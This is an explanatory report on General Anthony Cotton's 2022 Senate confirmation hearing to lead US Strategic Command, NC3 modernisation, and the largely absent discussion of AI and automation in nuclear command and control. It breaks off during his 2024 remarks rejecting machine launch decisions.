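# General Anthony Cotton's 2022 Confirmation Hearing and Automation in Nuclear Command and Control

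## What was the hearing, and what is nuclear command and control?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people that links the US president to the country's nuclear forces. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations and strategic deterrence, oversees it. On 15 September 2022, the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned General Anthony Cotton, an Air Force officer whom President Biden had nominated to lead STRATCOM. As commander, Cotton later stated a position on how much of a role artificial intelligence (AI) should have in nuclear decisions. The subject does not appear in his written answers to the committee or in the hearing transcript.

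### The nominee and the command

Cotton joined the Air Force in 1986 and started as a launch officer for the Minuteman III, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that the United States keeps in underground silos. According to his official biography, the U.S. Air Force's *General Anthony J. Cotton*, he later led a space surveillance crew at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, commanded a missile wing in Montana, and served as deputy director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. These postings gave him experience with sensors as well as missiles. From August 2021 he headed Air Force Global Strike Command, which supplies the bombers and ICBMs, two of the three legs of the US nuclear triad. The third is the Navy's ballistic missile submarines.

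In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for General Anthony J. Cotton*, Cotton named eight responsibilities that the President assigns to STRATCOM: strategic deterrence, nuclear operations, global strike, operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, missile defence, analysis and targeting, missile threat assessment, and leadership of the Defense Department's NC3 enterprise. The biography, current as of December 2025, no longer lists missile defence or targeting. Senator Jack Reed, the committee's chairman, said 150,000 military personnel operate the triad and NC3. According to the biography, the command itself has 41,000 people.

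The STRATCOM commander cannot order a nuclear strike. Only the President can authorise one, and military advisers must then transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper by Congress's research staff. The *Defense Primer* (2020) adds that the President does not need the agreement of the advisers or Congress. It cites General John Hyten, a former STRATCOM commander, who told senators at his 2016 confirmation hearing that his job was to give advice. Cotton described the post similarly, saying he would give the President as wide a range of options as he could.

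### How the Senate confirmed him

Before a hearing, the committee sends the nominee advance policy questions and publishes the answers. Cotton answered 125 of them, on topics from arms control to preventing sexual assault. The public session ran from 10:00 to 11:41 a.m., with each senator taking a turn. Afterwards, senators may send questions for the record, which the nominee answers in writing for the official hearing volume. Senator Deb Fischer said she would send one about critics who call the nuclear deterrent a relic of the Cold War.

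Nominees speak conditionally throughout this procedure. The index to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2022), lists 54 uses of the word "confirmed", most of them in the phrase "if confirmed". On several contested matters, Cotton promised to assess the issue but did not take a position.

The Congressional Record's *Executive Reports of Committees* (2022) shows that the committee reported the nomination favourably on 22 September, on condition that Cotton answer later requests to testify. The full Senate confirmed him on 29 September, two weeks after the hearing, according to the Congressional Record (2022). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senate Confirms Saltzman as Next Space Force CSO* reported that it did so by voice vote. Cotton commanded STRATCOM from December 2022 to December 2025. His deputy, Vice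 Admiral Richard Correll, succeeded him, as ExecutiveGov's *Senate Confirms Richard Correll as New STRATCOM Commander* reported.

### What the senators asked about

Senators returned most often to deterring China and Russia at the same time. Reed said that deterrence theory was developed for two competitors, and that a third now required new rules. Cotton said that as recently as 2018 American officers had thought China practised minimal deterrence, which relies on a small nuclear force. By 2022, he said, China had "a bona fide triad", and Senator Dan Sullivan pointed to three new missile fields with about 120 silos each. Cotton promised Senator Josh Hawley that STRATCOM would analyse what forces it needed to deter both countries into the 2030s. He also told Senator Jeanne Shaheen that some American-made components for new weapons, which once took about 10 days to source, were taking up to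 90, and that he worried about the effect on schedules.

The sharpest policy dispute was over a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. The Biden administration had announced in March 2022 that it would cancel the programme. Months later General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Admiral Charles Richard, then STRATCOM's commander, told lawmakers that they disagreed, according to Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM nominee to ‘assess’ controversial sea-launched nuke before cancellation*. Cotton agreed with them that the US had a capability gap that needed filling, but he would not say that this missile should fill it, because he had not yet assessed the weapon. No senator suggested blocking his nomination, according to Breaking Defense.

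Senator Elizabeth Warren treated the same dispute as a matter of civilian control. She cited an open letter in which eight former secretaries of defense and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs called for recommitting to that principle, and she accused Richard of lobbying Congress against the President's nuclear budget. She asked Cotton whether civilians or generals should decide policy, including on nuclear programmes. "Policy is made by civilians, ma'am", Cotton replied. He agreed that publicly lobbying against the President's position would be inappropriate, but said he could always offer the committee his "best military advice".

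That reservation matters because Reed had earlier asked Cotton to promise to give his personal views even where they differed from the administration's, and Senator Angus King had pressed the point again. Cotton agreed both times. Neither he nor the senators said where candid advice to Congress ends and lobbying begins. Warren also objected to "unfunded priorities" lists, in which commands ask Congress for money beyond the President's budget, and called ten years of nuclear weapons spending unaffordable. The official transcript gives her figure as $364 billion, but *Senator Warren Asks STRATCOM Commander on the Importance of Civilian Control* (2022), from her own office, gives $634 billion, so the transcriber probably swapped two digits.

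### From a reported launch to an executed order

Cotton also spoke about modernising NC3, which STRATCOM manages through an office called the NC3 Enterprise Center. NC3 is old and scattered. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that, by some estimates, it comprises about 250 ground, air and space systems. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the demand on it as "always/never": a presidential launch order must always get through, under any conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority.

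To see how the parts work together, suppose a satellite detects a plume of heat above a foreign missile field. An ICBM can reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes, so all the steps described below must fit within that time, and the President has only the time left after the earlier steps.

*Detection.* Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it in mid-flight. Machines already do most of this work, since no person could watch the whole globe for a heat signature. Software can separate a missile's exhaust plume from background heat and calculate where the missile is going. Operators check that the equipment is working and report what it has detected.

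*Assessment.* A second network, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, combines the data to determine whether an attack is under way. It relies on "dual phenomenology", the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A fault or unusual light that misleads an infrared sensor should not affect the radar. At this stage, a machine could match the tracks, estimate the targets and calculate how probable each explanation is. A person has to judge whether the overall picture makes sense, which may depend on things sensors don't measure, such as a political crisis or an announced test.

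In 2022 US Space Command ran the sensors and the missile warning centre, while STRATCOM remained responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. Cotton wrote that he also wanted to add data from "non-traditional" sensors. More data can make a warning more reliable, but people or software must sort it in the same few minutes.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) says that if the warning holds up, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and other advisers. According to the Department of Defense, in a crisis the President hears how likely a nuclear strike is to achieve its objectives, along with its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications. Software could connect the participants, calculate the expected effects of each option and draft a summary. The advisers make recommendations and are accountable for them.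 Cotton wrote that such advice should weigh, among other things, the consequences of *not* using strategic forces. Those consequences depend partly on what the other side will do next, which a calculation of blast damage cannot predict.

*Decision.* The President alone decides, and may decide to do nothing. A machine could at most recommend a course of action. When King asked about hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at high speed and can shorten warning time, Cotton said better sensors were necessary "because I need to give decision space to the decision maker".

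The President proves his identity to the military with a code he carries. A command centre then issues an Emergency Action Message, a coded order to the missile crews, bombers and submarines. STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska can send these messages, and aircraft can relay orders if an attack destroys the centres on the ground. Machines can encrypt the message, find a working route for it, repeat it and check its codes. People confirm that the order came from the President and that the message matches what he ordered.

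This part of the system has a long history of automation. In the 1960s the United States developed the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a transmitter on top of an ICBM that would broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them. It automated how a launch order was delivered, but people still had to give the order. Cortino and Murphy include the system in their history of NC3.

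*Execution.* The crews check the message against their own codes and then act on it. Cotton's first job in the Air Force was as one of the officers who turn the keys in a Minuteman launch centre. Computers guide the missile after launch. A computer could technically do the crew's part too, but the "never" half of the requirement is an obstacle, because a crew that has to check and act is one more barrier between a false or unauthorised order and a launch.

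### Where automation could enter

Automation means having a machine do a step that a person would otherwise do, and it takes very different forms. In fixed-rule automation, engineers write down in advance what the machine will do. Examples include an alarm that sounds when two sensors agree and a radio that switches frequency when a link fails. Testers can compare the machine's behaviour with the written rule. The weakness is that the machine still follows the rule in cases the engineers did not foresee.

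AI decision support is software that gathers, sorts or analyses information for a person making a decision. A model trained on past launches might classify a new exhaust plume or rank explanations for an unusual radar track. It can handle inputs that nobody wrote a rule for, but its errors are harder to predict than those of rule-based software, and there is no data from real nuclear attacks to train it on. The person who receives its output has only minutes to question it.

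Delegated launch authority means that someone or something other than the President is permitted to order or carry out a nuclear launch without a new presidential decision. It does not require AI. A simple device would have this authority if it were set to fire whenever headquarters fell silent for an hour. Even a very capable AI model has no launch authority if it only summarises intelligence. The use of AI in NC3 therefore does not by itself mean that a machine can launch a nuclear weapon.

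Officials usually answer the second question by promising a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take the relevant action or decision before the system can proceed. How much protection this gives depends on the step at which the person acts and what they know. A President could make the decision alone, with full authority, based on a warning that software has misclassified and no adviser has had time to check. This would satisfy the requirement at the decision step, even though the error entered two steps earlier, at assessment. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, writes that the system must supply the President with "accurate, tailored information" as well as the means to consult and to give orders. Tailoring information involves choosing what to leave out, so whoever or whatever makes that choice has some influence over the decision without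 having the authority to make it.

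## What did Cotton tell the Senate about modernising NC3?

Cotton answered eleven written questions about NC3, numbers 67 to 77 in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for General Anthony J. Cotton, U.S. Air Force*, and four senators asked him about it at the hearing. Seven of the written answers mainly describe how the Pentagon had already divided the work. In two others he assesses staffing and cyber security, in one he promises to push for modernisation, and in one he puts off a judgement. He made his most specific promise at the hearing, to Senator King, who wanted him to have friendly hackers attack the systems.

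### Why STRATCOM took charge

Before 2018, several parts of the Defense Department shared the jobs of finding gaps in NC3, setting requirements and developing new equipment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) that the Air Force had improved its oversight of NC3 but had not yet focused on long-term needs, and that four programmes had compressed schedules. In *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018), GAO wrote that the department needed to better define roles and responsibilities across its nuclear forces.

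STRATCOM's commander created the NC3 Enterprise Center as a result of a task the Secretary of Defense set in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy. After a review of NC3 governance that year, Secretary Jim Mattis made STRATCOM the single operational commander for NC3, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congressional negotiators wrote that they expected "clear improvements in lines of authority and decision-making" to follow.

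The center belongs to STRATCOM's J6, the staff branch that handles communications. The committee asked Cotton about the "inherent challenge" of putting engineers and system designers inside a command whose job is to fight wars. He replied that the center draws on the military services' engineers and had absorbed the staff of an existing systems engineering office in October 2020. He added that the center's governance structure "mitigates any associated challenges", but he did not explain how.

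### Requirements, money and construction

Cotton said the STRATCOM commander manages NC3's daily operations, assesses risk, sets requirements for the whole system and directs the engineering that makes its parts work together. The center supports the commander in this and is designing the next generation of NC3, which Cotton expected to take about a decade.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, a civilian official, manages the portfolio of NC3 programmes, advises on their priority, and has the larger say over resources and acquisition. The Air Force, the Navy and the other services buy, run and maintain most of the equipment. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides communications for the whole department, has a few programmes of its own, including the Defense Red Switch Network, a secure telephone system.

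If the bombers needed a new satellite terminal, STRATCOM would specify what it had to do and connect to. The under secretary's office would weigh it against other NC3 programmes, and the Air Force would sign the contract and install the terminal. The commander is responsible for whether the system works, but other people control most of the money and all of the contracts.

The committee asked what would happen if STRATCOM and the Air Force or Navy disagreed about a particular system. Cotton listed three forums: a quarterly engineering board, a twice-yearly meeting on operational risk, and annual sessions of the Deputy's Management Action Group, a panel of senior officials led by the Deputy Secretary of Defense. He didn't say who makes the final decision. The deputy secretary's panel seems most likely to make it. If so, a dispute that the lower forums couldn't settle might wait months for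 the panel's annual session.

Another body, the Council on National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications Systems, sets priorities among a wider group of programmes, including those that would keep the government running in an emergency. Cotton wrote that the STRATCOM commander argues for NC3 there. A year after the hearing, GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2023), a summary of the agency's earlier work, still recommended clearer roles for the organisations that oversee nuclear forces.

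In question 76, the committee asked about a possible remedy, giving the center a limited power to buy systems or to test ideas that the services would not normally take up. Cotton said he would defer any recommendation until he had evaluated the command. With its own money, the center could build a prototype and show a reluctant service that it works. But it would then be judging its own products against its own requirements, and it would take authority from the services and the under secretary. It was reasonable for Cotton to wait, since he had not yet run the center, but his answer gave the committee no indication of which way he leaned.

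He was more forthcoming about staff. The center had approval for enough posts with the right skills, he wrote, but "full resourcing of validated positions has yet to occur". He didn't say how many were empty. Private companies compete for the same engineers, and he promised to recruit from universities and industry. In March 2025 he told senators that STRATCOM was under a hiring freeze, though it could apply for waivers (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command*, 2025). About 65 percent of the headquarters staff were civilians. He said few had taken early retirement and that he had fired no one, but the freeze probably made specialist posts harder to fill.

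### The "tapestry"

In his opening statement at the 2022 hearing, Cotton said that modernising and sustaining NC3 was "just as important as the weapons system platforms themselves". He called the current system secure and resilient, and promised to keep it ahead of the threat. "We will always build in margin", he said. But when asked in written questions about the major challenges of the job, he listed NC3 and the missile warning system among the modernisation efforts he supported, and wrote that many of these had "little to no margin for delay". He may have meant spare capability by the first "margin" and spare time by the second.

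Senator Fischer was concerned that Congress would concentrate on missiles, submarines and bombers and forget the systems that connect them. Cotton told her that some committee members called NC3 the fourth leg of the triad. "I call it the tapestry", he said. His image fits NC3 better than a fourth leg does, because the other three legs all depend on NC3 to receive an order. Fischer had some grounds for concern, since according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* (2026), NC3 modernisation has had less attention from scholars and policymakers than the modernisation of delivery systems.

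Senator Rounds asked Cotton to name the biggest challenge in upgrading command and control. Cotton first said he did not know if he saw one, because modernising communications never ends. He then named "being able to link the legacy systems with the modernized systems". The military cannot switch NC3 off while it installs a replacement, so for years a new satellite terminal may have to exchange messages with a much older ground network. Engineers have to build and test an interface for each such pairing, and orders must get through correctly whether they pass from old equipment to new or from new to old. Cotton said he was pleased with the center's work on this, but gave no dates or measures of progress.

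The Senate Armed Services Committee transcript gives Cotton's phrase for his goal as "NC2 over assured comms" in his answer to Fischer and "NC3 over shared comms" in his answer to Rounds. NC2 means nuclear command and control, without the communications. The difference between "assured" and "shared" matters more, because assured communications get through whatever happens, while shared communications would carry nuclear and other traffic over the same network.

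"Assured" is probably right in both places. Cotton introduced the second version as something he had already said. The transcriber also made other mistakes, such as printing one of Cotton's replies to Senator Rosen under Chairman Reed's name. The National Institute for Public Policy's lightly edited *Selections from Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Anthony J. Cotton* keeps "assured" in the answer to Fischer and leaves out the answer to Rounds. Admiral Correll, Cotton's successor, also spoke of "assured" NC3 in testimony that U.S. Strategic Command (2025) published.

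A doubtful word in a transcript is poor evidence that Cotton was proposing that nuclear and conventional forces share systems, though the idea is plausible. The military's hardened communications satellites already serve both, and the Congressional Research Service reports that officials have discussed integrating the two command systems.

### Isolation, connection and friendly attacks

In answer 77, Cotton wrote that the nuclear deterrent's protection against cyber attack "remains high". He credited improvements in cyber security, the isolation of numerous systems, and redundancy. This was an unclassified summary, and he gave no test results. He also warned that the systems' defences had to improve because adversaries were interested in them and the department was about to modernise many of them.

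The first two parts of his testimony on this are in tension. A system that connects to nothing is hard for a distant hacker to reach. Linking old systems with new ones, the task he described to Rounds, removes some of that isolation, and each connection gives an attacker another possible way in. Redundancy can weaken too, because two routes for a message offer less protection if a flaw in shared software can disable both. The old equipment is wearing out, so these risks don't justify keeping it, but Cotton's favourable assessment applied to the system as it stood in 2022 and may not hold for its replacement.

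Rosen raised the same problem in the hearing, saying that the communications and data-processing networks connecting NC3 could leave it open to cyber attack. She cited an April 2021 audit by the Energy Department's inspector general that found weaknesses in the department's unclassified networks, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US warheads. She also asked about equipment from the Chinese company Huawei near ICBM fields. Cotton said the military was looking into the Chinese activity. He agreed that the warhead agency should be as secure as the command systems but did not commit to a remedy, saying the officials responsible would have to "figure out how to get to the end state".

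Cotton gave King a firmer answer on security testing. King asked him to commit to red teaming, in which a group plays the enemy, and to penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a particular system. He also wanted "hackers for hire". King said nobody knows how secure a system is until someone attacks it, and he wanted the attack to be a friendly one. Cotton replied that this would be "one of the first directions I would give to the NEC" (the NC3 Enterprise Center).

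In this promise, unlike most of his others, Cotton named an action, an office and a rough time. His written promises to give the services guidance and to advocate for NC3 funding were closer to a description of the job. King had asked about systems under development, so Cotton's answer to King did not clearly cover the old ones. Cotton also did not say who would do the testing or whether the committee would see the results.

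Some testing was already compulsory, because US law requires the Defense Department to assess NC3's resilience to cyber attack every year. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, Congress also ordered an independent review of cyber and other risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use, and in the act for fiscal 2024 it required a "threat-driven cyber defense construct" for NC3. The NC3 section of Cotton's written testimony as commander, *Statement of Anthony J. Cotton* (2024), mentions cyber certification of the upgrades but not the friendly attacks King had asked for. The results of such attacks would probably be classified, so the public cannot easily check whether Cotton kept the promise.

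### What became of the modernisation

The projected cost of NC3 and early warning has risen. Arms Control Today (2021) reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $94 billion over ten years, and the Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. The comparison is rough because the second estimate covers a later decade and neither adjusts for inflation. Arms Control Today also described the first figure as modernisation costs, whereas the second includes the cost of running existing systems.

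The estimate for a narrower set of items also rose. The Congressional Budget Office (2023) put the combined ten-year cost of modernising NC3, early warning and the nuclear weapons laboratories at $108 billion. The 2025 report put it at $151 billion, including $79 billion for NC3 and early warning. The office linked that $79 billion to the Space Force's plans for many more satellites to detect and track missiles. In its figures for individual programmes, the office assumes that they will stay on budget, but it notes that they often do not.

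The table shows the main replacements as the Congressional Research Service described them in January 2026, with the money the Defense Department requested for fiscal 2026.

| Existing system | Replacement | Status | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites that detect missile launches | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites, then larger numbers in lower orbits | In development | $3.5 billion, plus $9.4 billion from a separate 2025 budget law, for all missile warning and tracking from space |
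| Hardened communications satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | In development | $1.3 billion |
| E-4B, the President's airborne command centre | E-4C | Sierra Nevada Corporation won the contract in April 2024 | $1.8 billion |
| E-6B, as a relay for orders to submarines | E-130J | The Navy is upgrading the E-6B to fly until fiscal 2038 | $1.2 billion |
| E-6B, as an airborne command post that can launch ICBMs | "Looking Glass-Next" | The Air Force announced a meeting with industry in December 2025 | No separate figure |

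In February 2024, Cotton reported that the current hardened communications satellites were all in orbit and that nearly all the terminals that let command posts use them were in place. But the military had launched the first of those satellites in 2010, so most of that work came before his time at STRATCOM. He also reported progress on the linking problem he had described to Rounds. The Air Force and Navy were modernising two separate networks for nuclear messages, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System and Nova, so that they would work together better.

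Replacing an old system can open a gap elsewhere, as the E-6B aircraft shows. It relays orders to the nuclear forces and carries a backup STRATCOM command post whose crew can launch ICBMs if the ground centres are lost. Cotton told the committee in 2024 that the E-6B's successor would only relay orders and had to be ready by fiscal 2038. In 2025 he said a study was under way to help decide the future of the airborne command post. Congress then restricted some Air Force funds until the service reported how it planned to acquire a new one.

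Some NC3 work is also part of weapons programmes. Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III, comes with a new command and control network and thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable, so a delay to the missile may also delay the network. In September 2022 Cotton wrote that Sentinel had met every milestone so far, though he warned of supply and staffing problems. By 2025 the Congressional Budget Office was reporting significant cost growth in the programme, not all of which was yet included in its estimates.

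The division of authority has changed less than the budget. STRATCOM kept its NC3 role under Correll, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In the fiscal 2024 defence act, Congress created a single budget category for NC3 and required a yearly assessment of its funding, which should make it easier to see when a service is neglecting its share. The commander still depends heavily on the Air Force. In March 2025 Cotton told senators that 68 percent of his NC3 capability came through Air Force Global Strike Command, which he used to lead. He was answering a question about an Air Force plan to move much of the control of its heavy bombers out of that command, and said he wanted to keep a single officer there who could answer for readiness, acquisition and staffing.

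At the same hearing, Fischer said she was eager for an update on the NC3 roadmap. The following month, Cotton told Congress that an assessment of the whole NC3 enterprise and development of the next generation were both still in progress. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO's annual review of weapons programmes in June 2025 identified possible cost and schedule problems in some NC3 systems.

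## Did the hearing address automation or AI?

The hearing did not address automation or AI. Neither the 125 questions that the Senate Armed Services Committee sent Cotton nor his answers mention either subject. The index of words spoken in the hearing transcript lists 15 uses of "NC3" but has no entry for "artificial", "automation", "autonomous", "algorithm", "machine" or "human". It has no entry for "intelligence" either, and its only use of "intel" is from Cotton's statement that his son was an intel analyst.

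The search behind this finding did not cover the official hearing volume. That volume would normally include Cotton's prepared statement, which the transcript leaves out, and any questions for the record. Senator Fischer promised a written question, and Senator King asked Cotton to consider, for the record, how to deter terrorists who obtain nuclear weapons. Neither subject is AI, but other senators could have sent questions without announcing them.

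The committee touched on automation without using the word. Its introduction to question 65 describes a command system that "fuses the data" from the ground and space sensors used for missile warning, a task done by software. Warning systems have relied on such software for so long that those involved may not have thought of it as automation.

### The passages that come closest

King came closest to the subject. He said that all his questions concerned changes in the strategic posture, and he raised electronic warfare, hypersonic weapons, cyber attack and nuclear terrorism, but not AI. On hypersonics, he said that China had put a glide vehicle into orbit, and that this radically changed how long the United States might have to react. Cotton agreed that the threat was serious and called it "a warning challenge". He wanted to look again at missile defence, missile warning and sensors with his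 fellow commanders, and in that context he spoke of giving "decision space to the decision maker".

Cotton used "decision maker" to mean a person. Earlier in the hearing he had spoken of "the decision maker, the President of the United States". Decision space is roughly the time and information the President has for choosing, and better sensors are only one way to increase it. Suppose a missile will land 25 minutes after launch, and the military needs 12 of those minutes to detect it, assess the attack and connect the President, which leaves 13 minutes for the decision. A satellite that detects the launch three minutes sooner would increase that to 16, and so would software that cuts three minutes from the assessment. However, the software may leave analysts less time to check the warning, while the satellite would not.

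Cotton mentioned only sensors as a remedy. In written answer 97 he again proposed a layer of sensors in space that could follow a hypersonic weapon from launch to target. The exchange with King shows that he was worried about time pressure, which is also a common argument for automation, but it does not show whether he wanted automation or would have resisted it. Supporters of faster software and people who want to protect human judgement could both quote "decision space", but they would be adding something that Cotton did not say.

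In answer 66, Cotton supported adding "non-traditional" sensors, meaning those outside the dedicated warning network. He wanted to use "all available real-time data", which people could hardly combine without software. That software could follow fixed rules, though, so the answer does not imply AI. The answer also leaves the later steps to people, since the information goes to the combatant commanders, who recommend a response to national leaders.

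Cotton's answer on missile defence comes closer to addressing who or what may fire. The committee asked about intercepting missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the engines are still burning. Cotton wrote in answer 99 that success would depend partly on "the policies permitting rapid engagement". With so little time, a commander might need permission in advance to fire an interceptor, or a computer might have to fire it. Cotton did not say which he meant. He was also writing about missile defence, and a person could easily accept automation there but reject it for nuclear launch.

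Answer 10 best supports human control. The committee asked what factors should shape advice to the President on using strategic forces. Cotton listed several and added that any decision would come through "a deliberative process involving the appropriate senior leaders across the government". A computer that launched weapons by itself would violate this, but an AI model that drafted the leaders' briefing would not. Cotton's description also suits a crisis that builds over days better than an attack already in the air, and he did not explain how the process would work if leaders had only a few minutes.

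The remaining passages are vaguer. In answer 60 Cotton promised to help field "innovative technologies". At the hearing he told Fischer that the department should modernise NC3 with "Next Gen technologies", and told Senator Rounds that it should move to "21st century technologies". All three phrases could cover AI, but they could also cover other new equipment, such as a satellite radio. In answer 109 he wrote that future wars would involve "data-based tools" and that senior leaders should understand the advantages and limitations of such technology. This may be the closest the written answers come to AI, but the question was about educating generals, admirals and senior civilians, not about nuclear command.

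### A questionnaire used three times

The Senate Armed Services Committee probably did not raise automation or AI because it was reusing an old list of questions. In October 2019 it had questioned Vice Admiral Charles Richard, Cotton's predecessor at STRATCOM. Its *Advance Policy Questions for VADM Charles Richard* (2019) contains eight questions on NC3. The NC3 Enterprise Center was then about a year old, and nearly all the questions are about how it would work with other offices or whether it had enough staff, while none are about what technology the new system should use.

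Cotton received all eight questions in 2022. The Senate Armed Services Committee split one of them in two and added questions on buying equipment and on cyber security, for a total of eleven. Three years later it asked Cotton's deputy and successor the same eleven, as its *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll* shows.

Whoever prepared the later list did not always check that the questions still made sense. The committee asked Correll for his views on transferring STRATCOM's missile defence mission to Space Command, although he stated in another answer that the transfer had taken place in 2023. It also asked him to assess "NC3 centers for cybersecurity of the NC3 system", a garbled phrase repeated from Cotton's questions three years earlier.

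The nominees' answers have a shared ancestry too, as the table shows.

| Subject of the question | Richard, 2019 | Cotton, 2022 | Correll, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on using strategic forces | A "thorough and deliberative process" with expertise from across government | A "deliberative process" among senior leaders | All relevant factors, with no mention of a deliberative process |
| Innovative ideas for STRATCOM | "Innovative technologies for the Joint Force" | The same phrase | The same phrase, plus "data advantage for decision advantage" |
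| Non-traditional warning sensors | Not asked | "All available real-time data" | Real-time data from a wider range of sources |
| Technical education of senior leaders | Competing for talented staff | "Data-based tools" | "Data-based tools", plus AI and machine learning |
| NC3 | Eight questions, no mention of AI | Eleven questions, no mention of AI | Eleven questions, no mention of AI |

The phrases "deliberative process" and "innovative technologies" in Cotton's answers also appear in the answers Richard had submitted three years earlier. Cotton presumably agreed with them, but it is unlikely that he or his staff chose the words with AI in mind, so they are weak evidence of his early thinking about people and machines. The reference to rapid engagement in Cotton's answer 99, however, has no counterpart in Richard's answer on boost-phase interception.

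In the row on education, Correll repeated most of Cotton's answer and added "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning" as an example of a technology that leaders should understand. Elsewhere he wrote that STRATCOM was developing "an automated and AI-ready capability" to help give forces a fuller picture of the electromagnetic environment, the radio and radar signals around them. So AI appeared in the 2025 answers, though still not in those about NC3. The closest Correll came in those was a promise to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for keeping the network reliable.

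By 2025, Cotton had spoken publicly about AI in nuclear command, and Correll was his deputy. Yet Correll answered eleven questions on NC3 that year without mentioning AI, so Cotton's failure to mention it in 2022 is weak evidence of what he thought. He may have had a firm view or none, and just answered the questions he was asked.

Reuse does not fully explain the absence of AI, because the Senate Armed Services Committee did revise the list. In 2022 it asked about cyber security. In 2025 it added a question on whether the President should be the sole authority for authorising and ending the use of nuclear weapons, to which Correll answered "Yes". The committee explained that there had been periodic calls to constrain the President's authority, so it seems to have been concerned about other people sharing the decision. Correll's answer would also exclude a machine with launch authority, but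 it does not apply to software that advises the President. The committee could therefore add a new subject when it wanted to, and in 2022 it did not add AI.

### Did the policy seem settled?

Senators may have thought there was nothing to ask. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping a human in the loop, and no senator at the hearing argued for anything else. The committee knew at least part of the review, because its questionnaire quotes the declaratory policy, the government's public account of when it would consider using nuclear weapons. Questions 33 to 38 then cover the wording of that policy, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, the review's fit with the wider defence strategy, the sea-launched cruise missile and the B83 bomb. The commitment on human control does not come up, and it is unclear from the questions whether the senators had read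 it by September.

However, the committee usually asks about a policy even when there is agreement on it. It asked Cotton whether he supported the declaratory policy, even though it described that policy as consistent with the views of several administrations. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Charles A. Richard* (2019) contains a clearer example. Senator James Inhofe, then the chairman, said he knew of nobody "around here" with any real interest in a no-first-use policy. He still asked Richard about it because the idea kept reappearing and he wanted the answers on the record.

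No first use had supporters outside the hearing room, and Inhofe wanted a future commander to contradict them. The calls to limit the President's authority probably prompted the 2025 question in the same way. Letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons probably had fewer supporters, so a senator had little reason to ask a nominee to reject it. That could explain the silence on launch authority. It is a weaker explanation for the silence on AI in warning and assessment, because people who agree that the President must decide can still disagree about how much of the preceding work to give to software.

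### What the public record may leave out

The senators also had little time, with sixteen of them sharing 101 minutes, and several used part of their turn to ask about home-state interests. Senator Mark Kelly asked about tanker aircraft based in Phoenix, Senator Rosen about the nuclear weapons laboratory in Nevada, and Senator Sullivan about stationing bombers in Alaska. No senator on the committee had a similar home-state interest in AI in nuclear command.

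Kelly, Sullivan and Senators Tim Kaine, Joni Ernst, Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren referred to earlier private meetings with Cotton, and several based their public questions on them. Hawley read back a remark about Taiwan that Cotton had made to him the day before. King and Rounds acknowledged that they could not discuss parts of electronic warfare and spectrum policy in an open hearing. Cotton may have talked about AI in one of those meetings or in a classified briefing, which the public record would not show.

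## What did Cotton say about AI as commander, and what rules apply now?

By August 2024, less than two years into his command of STRATCOM, Cotton was speaking publicly about AI. He told reporters, intelligence officials and a think tank audience that AI should help people analyse information and make plans, but must not make decisions about nuclear weapons. US policy sets a similar limit but is less clear about how far AI may influence the warnings and options that reach the President. Critics and supporters of AI in NC3 disagree mainly about how much of this influence to allow.

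### From the roadmap to "WarGames"

In March 2023, at his first posture hearing, where military commanders report to Congress each year, Cotton answered a question from Senator Fischer about NC3. He described a roadmap divided into periods of zero to five, five to ten and ten to fifteen years, according to the transcript in U.S. Strategic Command's *SASC Fiscal Year 2024 U.S Strategic Command and U.S. Space Command Posture* (2023). He told Senator King that US Cyber Command was working on both the existing system and its replacement. He did not mention AI in either answer, though he was describing a schedule rather than the technology in it.

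Cotton did not mention AI in his written testimony of February 2024 either. In it he promised to work with industry and universities on "safely integrating new technologies into our NC3 architecture". He also wrote that conventional hypersonic missiles could increase the President's "decision space" by offering a fast way to strike without crossing the nuclear threshold. He had used the same phrase about sensors in 2022.

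Cotton discussed AI with reporters at STRATCOM's annual deterrence conference on 13 August 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he wanted AI to help people analyse large amounts of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data. He said visitors to STRATCOM "will not see a WOPR there", using the computer from the 1983 film "WarGames" as an example of what he did not want. In the film, the Air Force gives WOPR control of its missile silos, and the computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

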